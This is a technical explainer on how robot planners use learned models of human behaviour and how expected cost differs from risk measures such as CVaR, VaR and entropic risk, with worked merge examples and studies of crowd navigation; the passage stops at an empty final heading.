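# Expected Cost or Risk Measure: How a Robot Weighs Uncertain Human Responses When It Plans

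## How does a robot plan against a learned model of people?

An automated car merging onto a motorway, or a delivery robot meeting someone in a narrow corridor, has to commit to a movement before it knows what the people nearby will do. Their response also depends on what the robot does. A driver who sees a gap closing may brake to let the other car in or speed up to take the gap. A common approach is to train a statistical model on recordings of human behaviour and use it as a simulator. For each movement the robot could make, the planning software generates many ways people might respond.

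A plan may go smoothly in ninety-nine simulated futures and end in a crash in the hundredth, but the software needs a single score to rank it against other plans. The score is usually the average cost over the simulated futures. Some planners instead use a risk measure, a function that typically gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. The choice can change what a robot does even when the model, the samples and the costs stay the same.

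### The planning loop

The response model is learned from data. It takes in the recent movements of everyone in the scene and returns a probability distribution over what they will do next, often conditioned on what the robot plans to do. A candidate plan is one sequence of robot actions that the software considers, such as braking gently for half a second and then steering left. Engineers write a cost function, which assigns a number to a candidate plan paired with one particular human response. The number is large for a crash and small for hard braking.

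Since the response is uncertain, each candidate plan has a cost distribution: the spread of costs it would incur across the possible responses. The software cannot usually compute this distribution exactly, so it draws some number M of responses from the model and works out the cost under each. The aggregate is the rule that then reduces the distribution to one score. If the aggregate is the expected cost, meaning the probability-weighted average, the score is approximately

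(1/M) × (cost under response 1 + … + cost under response M)

and the planner is risk-neutral. The plan with the lowest score wins. The robot carries out only the first part of it, often a few tenths of a second, before the software takes in what the people actually did and starts again with fresh candidates. This is replanning, which control engineers also call receding-horizon or model predictive control.

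### Why one predicted response is not enough

A planner could save a lot of computing by predicting one human response and planning around it. The trouble is that human responses tend to fall into distinct groups, or modes, with little in between. Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, give the example of a pedestrian who may pass an oncoming pedestrian on the left or on the right. The average of the two paths is a collision. (An expected cost does not make this mistake, because it averages the costs of the two responses and keeps the responses themselves apart.)

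Planning for the most likely response avoids the absurd average but ignores the other modes, which are often not rare. In *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) recorded pairs of drivers who had to swap lanes on a short stretch of simulated highway. When the two cars started level and at the same speed, the car in the left lane went first in 38.2% of trials, so a planner that always assumed the more likely order would have been wrong more than a third of the time. Even when the left car was 2 metres per second faster and a second away from drawing level, it passed in front in only 85.7% of trials.

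Schmerling and colleagues point to an accident as a warning against planning for a single outcome. On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled to the right of a wide lane to make a turn, but sandbags blocked its way. As it moved back towards the centre at under 2 mph, it struck the side of a city bus travelling at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. They cite the accident report that Google filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The report's narrative, reproduced in Crowe's *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (2016), mentions only the human test driver's belief that the bus would stop or slow. The software's prediction is described in Google's monthly account, Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), which says the car had detected the bus but "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it".

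It is unclear from either account whether the software had considered only that response or had also considered the other and given it a low probability. The crash is therefore a good example of what a wrong prediction can do, but a weaker example of the specific fault that Schmerling and colleagues had in mind. Google's engineers responded by revising the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield.

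A simulated comparison isolates the fault better. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) tested several planners on 20 merges from an on-ramp, with approaching drivers who ranged from cooperative to stubborn. All the planners used the same prediction network and search method. The version that planned on the single most likely response to each candidate plan collided in four of its 20 runs because it was too confident that the approaching car would give way. The version that sampled several responses never collided. These counts are too small to estimate either collision rate precisely, but the failure is what one would expect from the argument about modes.

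### The traffic-weaving planner

The lane-swapping recordings showed that drivers are unpredictable, but Schmerling and colleagues also used them to build a complete risk-neutral planner for the same manoeuvre, which they call traffic weaving. Two cars start roughly side by side, as at a highway junction where one is entering and the other leaving, and each must get into the other's lane before the road runs out. The planner is a useful example because every part of the planning loop is explicit.

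The data came from 19 pairs of people in a driving simulator. In 1,105 trials of about five seconds each, they swapped lanes within 135 metres without talking to each other, starting at around 29 metres per second (65 mph). Each driver's behaviour at each moment counts as a separate example of a response to the other car, so the trials yielded roughly 77,000 training examples.

From these the researchers trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that generates varied outputs for a given input. "Conditional" refers to the input, which here has two parts: everything both cars have done so far, and what the robot would do over the next 1.5 seconds under the candidate plan. A first network reads this input and assigns a probability to each value of a hidden variable, z. A second network takes the same input together with one value of z and generates the human's steering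 and acceleration a tenth of a second at a time, drawing each action at random in light of the ones before it. In symbols,

p(response | past, plan) = Σ p(z | past, plan) × p(response | past, plan, z)

where the sum runs over the values of z.

Training fits the network to the recorded responses without specifying what z should mean. Because z can take only a limited set of values, those values come to represent broad manoeuvres such as speeding up or slowing down. Ivanovic and colleagues, who include three of the planner's four designers, report that z had 25 possible values and that such models give appreciable probability to only a few of them at a time. The randomness in the second network covers variation within a manoeuvre, such as exactly when a driver lifts off the accelerator.

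Because the candidate plan is part of the input, the predicted human changes with it. If the robot's plan is to accelerate hard, the model may make braking the likelier response; if the plan is to brake, it may predict that the human will go first. (Ivanovic and colleagues caution that a model trained on recordings may confuse correlation with causation here.)

Given the model, the robot chooses a plan by a nearly brute-force search. The software divides the 1.5-second horizon into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window the robot can hold its speed, accelerate at 4 m/s², or brake at 3 or 6 m/s², and it can steer towards either lane, which makes eight possible actions. The first window is already under way while the computer plans, so the software searches over actions for the other four, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 candidate plans.

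The software draws 16 human responses to each of the 4,096 plans and averages the costs. Sixteen samples can easily miss a rare response, so this first pass only narrows the plans to the 32 most promising. The software then samples 1,024 responses to each of those and chooses the plan with the lowest average cost. Together, the two passes simulate nearly 100,000 human responses in about a quarter of a second on a single graphics card, just fast enough to replan every 0.3 seconds.

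What the software averages is a sum of four terms over the 15 time steps in the horizon:

- A collision term applies whenever the centres of the two cars are less than 8 metres apart lengthwise and less than 2 metres apart sideways. It grows as they get closer, from about 1,000 to 9,250 per time step.
- A control term charges the square of the robot's forward acceleration, so the hardest braking costs 36 per step.
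- A lane term charges for distance from the target lane, at up to 500 per metre, with a weight that rises as the end of the road approaches.
- The last term is a reward of up to 100 for states in which the two cars are moving apart lengthwise, which encourages the robot to settle who goes first.

A discount factor of 0.9 per step shrinks later costs, so a collision at the end of the horizon counts less than a quarter as much as one at the first step. Schmerling and colleagues concede that this cost function is rather ad hoc. They argue that predictions of an interaction are hard to trust over long periods, so a planner with a short horizon needs some hand-designed incentive to account for the more distant future.

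The collision term is much larger than the others, but it is finite, so lower costs elsewhere can offset it in the expected cost. A 1% chance of a time step that costs 5,000 adds 50 to the expected cost. Being ten centimetres further from the target lane for one step adds the same amount once the lane term has reached its full weight. The planner has no rule against plans with some probability of collision, so it chooses such a plan whenever the plan's other costs are low enough.

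People then drove against the robot in the same simulator. Schmerling and colleagues picked out one early decision in which the model predicted that the human would probably slow down if the robot accelerated hard, and would probably speed up and pass if it braked. Either action would have settled which car went first, but both took more control effort than waiting. Waiting and accelerating later had the lowest expected cost, so the robot waited.

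In two other trials, the human tried to cut in front. Both times, the robot began by edging towards the lane divider because it predicted that the human would yield. One driver did little at first, braked when the robot accelerated, and changed lanes behind it near the end of the road. The other driver kept accelerating. As evidence built up over successive rounds of replanning, the robot braked to let the human pass. Its cost function had no term for courtesy, so it yielded only because of its updated predictions and its own costs.

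These trials are illustrations, and they don't show how often a planner of this kind would crash or whether a more risk-averse one would have edged towards the divider at all. Schmerling and colleagues thought the desired behaviour was nearly impossible to quantify reliably with a human in the loop, and they report no collision rate and no comparison with any other aggregate.

When the group moved to a real vehicle, it added a safety controller instead of relying on expected cost alone. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) ran a modified version of the planner on a full-size car, with a virtual car or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled one in the human's role. The planner updated its plan about three times a second. The controller ran 100 times a second and overrode the plan, as little as possible,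 when the cars neared a position from which a collision might become unavoidable. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues explained in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) that the controller was needed partly because the planner treated safety as a matter of probability. The response model might also fail to capture dangerous but unlikely events, and the sampling was too slow to handle a human who suddenly defied the predictions.

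### Planners in 2026

Newer response models are larger and handle a whole traffic scene at once. Mustafa and colleagues use a network called SMART, which predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text, generating one short piece of movement at a time for every road user. To predict how people would respond to a candidate plan, the software feeds the robot's planned movements into the sequence, and the predicted movements of everyone else adapt at each step. Repeating this for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Mustafa and colleagues group similar plans and use one set of sampled responses for each group.

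*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) queries the same network for only five representative plans, then refines each plan against the reaction predicted for it. Conditioning the predictions on the robot's plan helped when the robot had to negotiate. In 30 lane-change scenarios, predictions that ignored the plan lowered the driving score by 4.36 points, from 89.07, mostly because the robot made slower progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, they made almost no difference.

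INTERACT, however, uses only one predicted reaction per plan, so it has no cost distribution to aggregate. The same is true of one of the predictors that *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) tested on a robot among pedestrians, because the planner received a single sample from the most likely mode. Mustafa and colleagues keep several responses per plan. They score each plan by its expected cost plus a penalty proportional to the estimated probability of collision, and they add a fixed penalty once that probability passes a threshold.

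## Why can an average and a risk measure choose different plans?

Suppose a car has only two candidate plans: merge ahead of another car or wait. If it merges first, the cost is 2 if the other driver yields and 100 if the driver doesn't and the cars collide. The response model gives these outcomes probabilities of 97% and 3%. If the car waits, the cost is 6 whatever the other driver does, because it loses only time.

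The numbers are hypothetical, but it is common for one plan to be slightly better most of the time and far worse occasionally. In the formulas below, C is the uncertain cost of a plan, P(…) is a probability and E[…] is a probability-weighted average.

### Expected cost and the worst case

expected cost = E[C] = Σ (probability of a response × cost under that response)

Going first has an expected cost of 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 4.94. Waiting has an expected cost of 6, so a risk-neutral planner goes. Over 1,000 such merges, going would cost about 4,940 in total and cause around 30 collisions, while waiting would cost 6,000 and cause none. The planner compares only these totals, even though the collisions account for about 3,000 of the 4,940. It would wait only if the probability of a collision exceeded about 4.1%.

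Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. The opposite extreme is to score each plan by its worst case:

worst case = the largest value of C over all responses considered possible

This gives 100 for going and 6 for waiting, so the car waits. It would also wait if the chance of a collision were one in a million, because the formula does not use probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

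Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, credit worst-case planning with great success in aerospace, and recommend it where engineers can reliably bound the disturbances a system will face. A human driver's behaviour is hard to bound in this way. A planner can instead consider only the modes its response model predicts, as *CogDrive* (2025) does when it requires a car's short-term plan to be safe in every predicted mode. But a plan's score may then depend on a single bad prediction. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) describes a simulated car that chose the plan with the best worst-case outcome. This planner was highly sensitive to noise in the predictions, and its manoeuvres often took the prediction network outside the range of its training data.

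### Value at risk and chance constraints

Value at risk sets aside a chosen share of the worst outcomes, the tail fraction α, and reports the highest cost among the rest:

VaR = the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ α

With α at 10%, the value at risk of going is 2, because the cost has only a 3% chance of exceeding 2. The car therefore goes. With α at 1%, the value at risk is 100 and the car waits. The score jumps directly from 2 to 100 as α drops below 3%.

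The size of the costs beyond the cutoff does not affect the score. If the collision cost 1,000 instead of 100, the value at risk at 10% would still be 2. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which a plan with a one-in-five chance of costing ten billion scores better on value at risk at 30%, because its cost at the cutoff is 0.01 lower. But Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that leaving out the size of extreme losses can help when a model estimates them poorly.

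A chance constraint is a cap on the probability of an event:

P(collision) ≤ cap

A probability cap excludes some plans but doesn't rank the rest, so the planner needs another aggregate to rank them. A 5% cap permits both going and waiting, and the planner goes because going has the lower expected cost, whereas a 1% cap permits only waiting. Capping the probability that the cost exceeds some level z is equivalent to limiting value at risk, since P(C > z) ≤ α holds exactly when the value at risk at α is no more than z.

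Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, but not for events that vary in severity. A limit on the probability of collision treats a scraped mirror and a fatal crash alike. Wang and Chapman even classify methods based on probabilities as risk-neutral, because a probability is itself the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

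### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it takes account of how bad those outcomes are. For going first, the worst 10% contains all of the collisions, which make up 3%, and enough of the smooth merges to fill the other 7%:

CVaR at 10% = (0.03 × 100 + 0.07 × 2) / 0.10 = 31.4

Waiting still scores 6, so the car waits. It would do so under much milder risk aversion too. For any α of at least 3%, the CVaR of going is 2 + 2.94/α, which stays above 6 until α reaches 73.5%. At an α of 100%, CVaR is the expected cost, and at 3% or below it is the worst case. (Finance papers often label the same measure by its confidence level, so the worst 10% appears there as 0.90.)

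Filling up the worst 10% is easy to get wrong. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes CVaR intuitively as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk. That is correct when costs vary continuously. In the merge example, however, the value at risk is 2 and every outcome costs at least 2, so this rule would return the ordinary average of 4.94. Averaging only the costs strictly above 2 would return 100. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that the calculation may have to count only part of a single outcome's probability. Here it counts 7 of the smooth merge's 97 percentage points.

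A planner that works from samples has the same problem. If it draws 16 responses per plan, as Schmerling and colleagues did in their first pass, the worst 10% is 1.6 samples. The CVaR of the sampled costs is then a weighted average of the two highest costs, with weight 1 on the highest and 0.6 on the second highest.

CVaR can also be written as the answer to a small minimisation problem, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced for investment portfolios:

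CVaR = the minimum over s of { s + (1/α) × E[max(C − s, 0)] }

We can think of s as money set aside in advance, with any cost above s covered at a penalty rate of 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves, on average, 1/α times the probability that the cost exceeds s. Raising s therefore lowers the total as long as that probability is greater than α, and the best s is the value at risk. For going first, raising s lowers the total until s reaches 2, after which only 3% of outcomes exceed it. The total is then 2 + 10 × 0.03 × 98 = 31.4, as before.

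This form lets a computer adjust the plan and s together, without first working out where each plan's tail begins. With M sampled responses, the expectation becomes an average over the samples. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that if the cost is a convex function of the plan, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, the combined problem is also convex and standard methods can find its best solution. A robot's cost is often not convex, because passing a person on the left or the right may be fine while the path between the two is a collision. A planner that scores a fixed list of candidate plans does not need to minimise over s, since it can sort each plan's sampled costs and average the highest ones.

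For simplicity, the 1999 derivation assumed that costs vary continuously. Rockafellar and Uryasev covered discrete costs, including those from a finite sample, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

### Entropic risk and mean-variance

Entropic risk keeps every outcome in the calculation but magnifies the large costs:

entropic risk = (1/θ) × log E[exp(θ × C)]

The exponential stretches high costs more than low ones, and the logarithm turns the average back into units of cost. With θ at 0.01, a cost of 2 becomes e^0.02, or 1.020, and a cost of 100 becomes e^1, or 2.718. Their weighted average is 1.0711. Its natural logarithm, 0.0687, divided by 0.01 gives 6.87, so the car waits. With θ at 0.005, the same steps give 5.76, so the car goes. Its choice changes at a θ of about 0.0062. Entropic risk approaches the expected cost as θ approaches zero, and the worst-case cost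 as θ grows.

When θ is small, entropic risk is close to the average cost plus a charge for variance. To see why, replace exp(θC) with the first terms of its series, 1 + θC + θ²C²/2. The average of this is 1 + θE[C] + θ²E[C²]/2. For small x, log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, so the logarithm of the average, up to terms in θ², is

θ × E[C] + (θ²/2) × (E[C²] − E[C]²)

The last bracket is the variance of the cost. Dividing by θ gives

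entropic risk ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) × variance of C

The approximation is good when θ is small enough that θ times the spread of the costs is well below 1. Going first has a variance of 0.97 × 0.03 × 98², or about 279.5. At a θ of 0.005, the approximation gives 5.64, close to the exact 5.76. At 0.01 it gives 6.34 instead of 6.87, and at 0.1 it gives 18.9 instead of 65.0. It is too low because it leaves out the skew of the distribution, which here comes from a small chance of a very high cost. The error can change the decision. At a θ of 0.007, the robot would go first if it used the approximate score of 5.92, but wait if it used the exact score of 6.16.

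Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, use entropic risk to steer a robot through crowds. Their method needs only samples from a response model and runs in real time. They considered this quite challenging with CVaR or chance constraints when the predictions have several modes. In exchange, they accept that entropic risk gives no statistical assurance of safety.

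It is also harder to choose θ than α. A tail fraction of 10% means the same thing in any application, while the effect of θ depends on the scale of the costs. If every cost in the merge example doubled, a planner with θ at 0.005 would switch from going to waiting, although nothing about the choice had really changed. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, argue that entropic risk is easy to interpret only where the variance approximation holds. (They and Wang and Chapman write the parameter with the opposite sign and at twice the size, so their −0.02 is 0.01 here.)

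Mean-variance uses the approximate form as an aggregate in its own right, with a weight λ chosen by the designer:

mean-variance = E[C] + λ × variance of C

In the merge example, the car waits if λ is above about 0.0038. Variance is a crude measure of danger because both unexpectedly low and unexpectedly high costs increase it, and a large λ can produce absurd choices. With λ at 1, going first scores 284.4. A plan that always caused a collision, at a cost of 100, would have no variance and would score 100, so the planner would choose a certain collision over a 3% chance of the same collision. Majumdar and Pavone show the same fault with a milder example, and it is one reason they want robots to use risk measures that satisfy certain axioms.

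### When the aggregates disagree

The same two plans and the same probabilities lead to either choice:

| Aggregate | Go first | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 4.94 | 6 | Go |
| Worst case | 100 | 6 | Wait |
| Value at risk, α = 10% | 2 | 6 | Go |
| Value at risk, α = 1% | 100 | 6 | Wait |
| CVaR, α = 80% | 5.68 | 6 | Go |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 31.4 | 6 | Wait |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.005 | 5.76 | 6 | Go |
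| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 6.87 | 6 | Wait |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.0025 | 5.64 | 6 | Go |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.005 | 6.34 | 6 | Wait |
| Expected cost with a 5% cap on collisions | 4.94 | 6 | Go |
| Expected cost with a 1% cap on collisions | Excluded | 6 | Wait |

An average and a risk measure can choose different plans only if the plans' cost distributions differ in shape. If one distribution is the other shifted upwards, every aggregate in the table rises by the same amount, so they all rank the plans in the same order. When one plan has a lower cost than another under every human response, only mean-variance can prefer the higher-cost plan. For example, the choice of aggregate does not matter when a planner compares a clear lane with an equally fast lane that has a pedestrian in it.

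Expected cost and a risk measure can lead to the same choice even when the plans' cost distributions differ in shape, because the gap between the averages may outweigh that difference. If waiting cost less than 4.94 instead of 6, it would be the better plan by both expected cost and CVaR at 10%. If it cost more than 31.4, going would be better by both. The two measures lead to different choices only between those values, where going is cheaper on average and waiting is cheaper in the tail.

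Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that value at risk, CVaR and mean-variance all select the same portfolio when losses are normally distributed and the investor's minimum required return is a binding constraint. For normal losses, value at risk at 10% is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. Among plans with the same mean, both therefore favour the one with the smallest spread, as mean-variance does. Costs that depend on whether a driver yields instead fall into separate clumps, one for each mode, so value at risk and CVaR at the same 10% can recommend opposite actions.

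With a continuous range of plans, a risk measure may adjust the plan instead of reversing it. Smith and Chapman give the example of a controller that must choose a correction u before a random disturbance w arrives, at a cost of u² + (w + u)². The disturbance has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a longer tail of negative values. The expected cost is 1 + 2u², so a risk-neutral controller makes no correction. But a small positive u partly cancels the large negative disturbances, which cause the highest costs. Setting u to 0.25 raises the expected cost by 0.125 and lowers the variance of the cost by 0.25. Controllers that minimise mean-variance or CVaR accept some increase in expected cost in return for lower risk, and the size of the increase depends on λ or α. In this example, the u that minimises CVaR is different for every tail fraction.

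### The average cost and the cost of the average response

All of these aggregates keep the possible responses apart. Averaging them first, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian who may pass on the left or the right, is a different calculation:

average cost: E[cost(plan, response)]

cost of the average response: cost(plan, E[response])

A plan's average cost is easy to confuse with the cost of the average response because both involve an average, and the second is much quicker to compute. Suppose a robot car plans to change lanes at a point where the other driver is equally likely to be 15 metres ahead, having passed, or 15 metres behind, having yielded. A collision costs 100 and happens if the cars are within 8 metres of each other. The plan is safe in both cases, so its average cost is zero. But the other car's average position is level with the robot, so the cost of the average response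 is 100. A planner that used the cost of the average response would reject this safe plan because of a position the other driver will not be in.

The error can also make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose a second plan puts the robot 15 metres further forward, and the other driver behaves as before. The cars now collide half the time, so the average cost is 50. But the other car's average position is 15 metres behind the robot, so the cost of the average response is zero.

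When a planner uses an average of the possible responses, the averaging is usually unintentional and may come from the prediction network. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) shows a car approaching an intersection where it might go straight or turn right. A network that could output only one path predicted roughly the mean of the two. The review *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019) explains that such a network may do this because it reduces the prediction error. For example, if training penalises the square of the error, the mean is the best single prediction, even when no driver ever takes that path.

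Giving the network several outputs did not solve the problem by itself. When Cui and colleagues trained two to four outputs on their probability-weighted error, the error six seconds ahead stayed between 4.13 and 4.17 metres, compared with 4.14 for a single output. They attribute this to mode collapse, in which the outputs fail to separate into distinct manoeuvres. Training worked when they updated only the path closest to the one the driver took, so that each output came to specialise in one kind of manoeuvre.

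For some cost functions, averaging the disturbance before calculating the cost doesn't change the plan. In Smith and Chapman's example, the average disturbance is zero, which gives a cost of 2u². The expected cost is exactly 1 higher for every u, so both calculations lead a risk-neutral controller to make no correction. The difference isn't constant for a collision cost, because that cost is high when two cars are close together and zero when they are far apart in either direction.

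Averaging the responses leaves only one cost for each plan, so applying a risk measure afterward changes nothing. The same is true if the planner considers only the most likely response. In the merge example, that response is to yield, so going costs 2 and waiting costs 6, and the car goes even if its designers meant it to be risk-averse.

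## How does a robot's behaviour change when it becomes risk-averse?

In the merge example, the robot waited instead of going when it used a risk measure. Testing whether the same happens with a learned model of people means changing only the aggregate. Nishimura and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of this kind. Because their planner minimises entropic risk, they could make the same robot risk-neutral by setting θ to 0 or risk-averse by setting it to 1, with the same response model, costs and number of samples. They tested both values on recordings of real crowds, in a simplified crossing and in a room with five people.

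### How the planner improves a plan

The response model, Trajectron++, is a descendant of the traffic-weaving network and predicts the movements of everyone in a scene together. The planner draws 30 futures from it, each 4.8 seconds long. A plan's cost in each future rises when the robot strays from a straight path to the goal at a set speed, accelerates or comes near people. The penalty for coming near people follows a bell curve centred on each person. It adds 100 per second at zero distance, 67 at 40 centimetres (which counts as a collision), 8 at one metre and almost nothing at two metres.

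Planning starts from the plan that the robot is already following. The software tries replacing 0.4 seconds of it with each of 16 constant accelerations, and keeps whichever version has the lowest entropic risk, including the unchanged one. It then looks for a very short burst of some other acceleration that would lower the risk further. For each sampled future it calculates D, the rate at which the cost would change as the burst grows from zero length. A risk-neutral planner would average D over the futures. Differentiating the formula for entropic risk gives a different average:

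rate of change of the risk = E[exp(θ × C) × D] / E[exp(θ × C)]

The planner weights each future in proportion to exp(θ × C), where C is the cost of the current plan in that future, so it mostly makes the changes that help in the futures where the current plan does badly. If the best burst has a negative rate, a short enough burst must lower the estimated risk, and the software tries eight lengths of up to 0.08 seconds. The whole cycle takes a tenth of a second.

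At a θ of 1, a future whose cost is 5 higher than the others' gets 148 times the weight of each, or about five times the weight of the other 29 combined. Passing someone at 70 centimetres instead of a metre for a quarter of a second is enough to add 5 to the cost. The estimated risk is also at most log 30, or 3.4, below the highest of the 30 sampled costs. With these costs, the risk-averse setting therefore comes close to planning for the worst sampled future, and the experiments compare two settings near opposite ends of the range of risk aversion.

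### Replayed crowds

Nishimura and colleagues put a simulated robot into three clips from public recordings of pedestrians (ETH, HOTEL and UNIV). They ran each setting 100 times per clip, with different random seeds and goals, and trained the forecaster without the recordings used to test it. The pedestrians replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the robot, so the forecasts did not take its plan into account.

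| Clip | Length | Pedestrians | Spread of closest distance to a person, θ = 1 against θ = 0 | Progress to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 10 s | 16 | 11% lower | Spread 3.9% higher |
| HOTEL | 10 s | 8 | 12% lower | Spread 2.3% higher |
| UNIV | 20 s | 95 in total, 36 to 54 at a time | 24% lower | Robot could not approach the goal |

The spread is the standard deviation across runs. The distance at which the risk-averse robot passed people varied less, but its progress varied slightly more in the two sparser clips. This trade-off is to be expected, since only the collision penalty depends on what people do.

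Even with 300 runs per setting, the evidence is limited. If the distances are roughly normally distributed and the two sets of runs are independent, chance alone would typically move the ratio of their standard deviations by about 10%. The differences for ETH and HOTEL are barely larger than that, and only the one for UNIV is clearly larger. A smaller spread in distance also doesn't mean fewer collisions if the average distance also falls.

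The change in how the robot moved around people was easier to see than the change in distance. In one pair of HOTEL runs with the same random seed, the closest distances differed by only 3 centimetres and progress was almost equal, but only the risk-averse robot let people go first when their paths might cross its own.

### Yielding and keeping a distance

To test this difference in isolation, Nishimura and colleagues simulated a single person walking across the robot's path at a steady average speed, with some random variation. They ran 100 simulations at each θ value of 0, 0.5 and 1. The robot yielded more often as θ increased.

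They then returned θ to 0 and varied the collision penalty, changing its height in one set of runs and its width in another. Raising θ, the penalty's height or its width tended to increase the robot's closest distance to the person, but only θ had a consistent effect on whether the robot yielded. Nishimura and colleagues conclude that the penalty adjusts a manoeuvre locally, whereas θ influences which manoeuvre the robot chooses.

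This is their most useful finding for an engineer, because it suggests that changing θ has an effect that tuning the costs does not. But it comes from one toy scene, with one penalty shape and a person who never reacts. The trend also covers only a few settings, so another penalty might still make the robot yield. Theory is better suited than simulation to answering that question.

### Five people and a robot

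In the room experiment, people could respond to the robot. Five volunteers walked between assigned points at normal speed, swapping assignments after every run, and didn't know the robot's exact goal. A motion-capture system tracked everyone. Nishimura and colleagues tested both values of θ with forecasts that ignored the robot's plan, as in the replayed crowds, and with forecasts conditioned on each candidate plan.

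With forecasts that ignored its plan, the robot was too conservative at a θ of 1 and unsafe at a θ of 0. With forecasts conditioned on its plan, it had no collisions at either setting, and a θ of 1 gave the best average performance and the least variation in closest distance.

Each of the four combinations had only five runs. A robot with a 25% chance of colliding in each run would still complete five runs without a collision 24% of the time, and ten runs 6% of the time. The experiment therefore can't establish that either plan-conditioned robot was safe, or that one was better than the other. The results do suggest that the forecasts mattered at least as much as θ, and that extra caution did not make up for a forecast that left out people's reactions.

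### The freezing robot problem

The robot's failure to approach its goal in UNIV is an example of what Trautman and Krause (2010) called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a way through usually exists.

A robot freezes in a crowd when it finds no acceptable route. Uncertainty contributes to this because a simple predictor spreads each person's possible positions wider with every second it looks ahead, until they cover the room. Several groups had therefore tried to prevent freezing by predicting each person's movement more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this can only postpone the problem, because even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk could freeze if it treated those paths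 as fixed whatever it did. Each path takes up space, so as people are added to a room, the best remaining route gets worse until no acceptable route is left.

The fault appears when a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even if the robot predicts their current paths perfectly, it finds no gap and has to go around the whole row. A human would keep walking, expecting the row to open slightly, which it usually does.

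Risk aversion makes a robot freeze sooner. Suppose each person nearby has a 2% chance of stepping into the robot's path, independently of the others. With six people, the chance that at least one does is 11%. If a collision is the worst outcome, CVaR at 10% scores the plan the same as a certain collision, while expected cost gives the collision a weight of only 11%. With 50 people the chance rises to 64%, and a risk-neutral planner may well stand still too. But if people made room for the robot, and the chance per person were actually 0.2%, the chance that at least one stepped into its path would be just under 10% even with 50 people. A planner whose forecasts leave out that cooperation overstates the danger of moving, and a risk measure gives the overstated danger extra weight.

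This changes how to interpret the risk-averse robot's two failures. In UNIV, the forecasts correctly left out the robot's influence, because recorded people can't make way for it. The result shows the effect of caution in a crowd that never cooperates, and probably exaggerates how badly the same robot would do among people who can see it. In the room, people could make way, but the plan-blind forecasts didn't account for this, so the robot was more cautious than it needed to be.

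A robot that freezes can still be unsafe. Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at busy times. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. In one run, a robot whose planner did not account for people making room swerved so far to avoid them that it hit a wall.

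Assuming that people always give way would be just as wrong. Trautman warns that a robot planning on that basis would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous, since it would act as if it controlled the crowd. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's paths jointly. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them. Plan-conditioned forecasts like those in the room experiment fall between the two assumptions, since how often people give way in them depends on the network's training data.

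Caution can also make a robot freeze if the planner applies it to the whole scene instead of to each plan. *Don't Risk It!* (Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues, 2026) compares its planner with SCOPE, which enlarges obstacles on its map according to how uncertain the forecast is. The paper's planner predicts a probability distribution for the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle along each candidate plan, and penalises plans whose gap may fall below a safety margin. An uncertain forecast on the far side of the room then has little effect on a plan that doesn't go there.

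In a simulated lobby with 45 pedestrians, the plan-specific method reached the goal without a collision in 85% of 100 runs and took 13.0 seconds on average, while SCOPE succeeded in 78% and took 15.2 seconds. The difference in success rate could easily be due to chance. The difference became much clearer when Pulicken and colleagues added noise to the robot's laser sensor. Over 50 runs, the plan-specific method succeeded in 86% and took 13.4 seconds, while SCOPE succeeded in 64% and took 27.0 seconds.

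### Capping the probability of a collision

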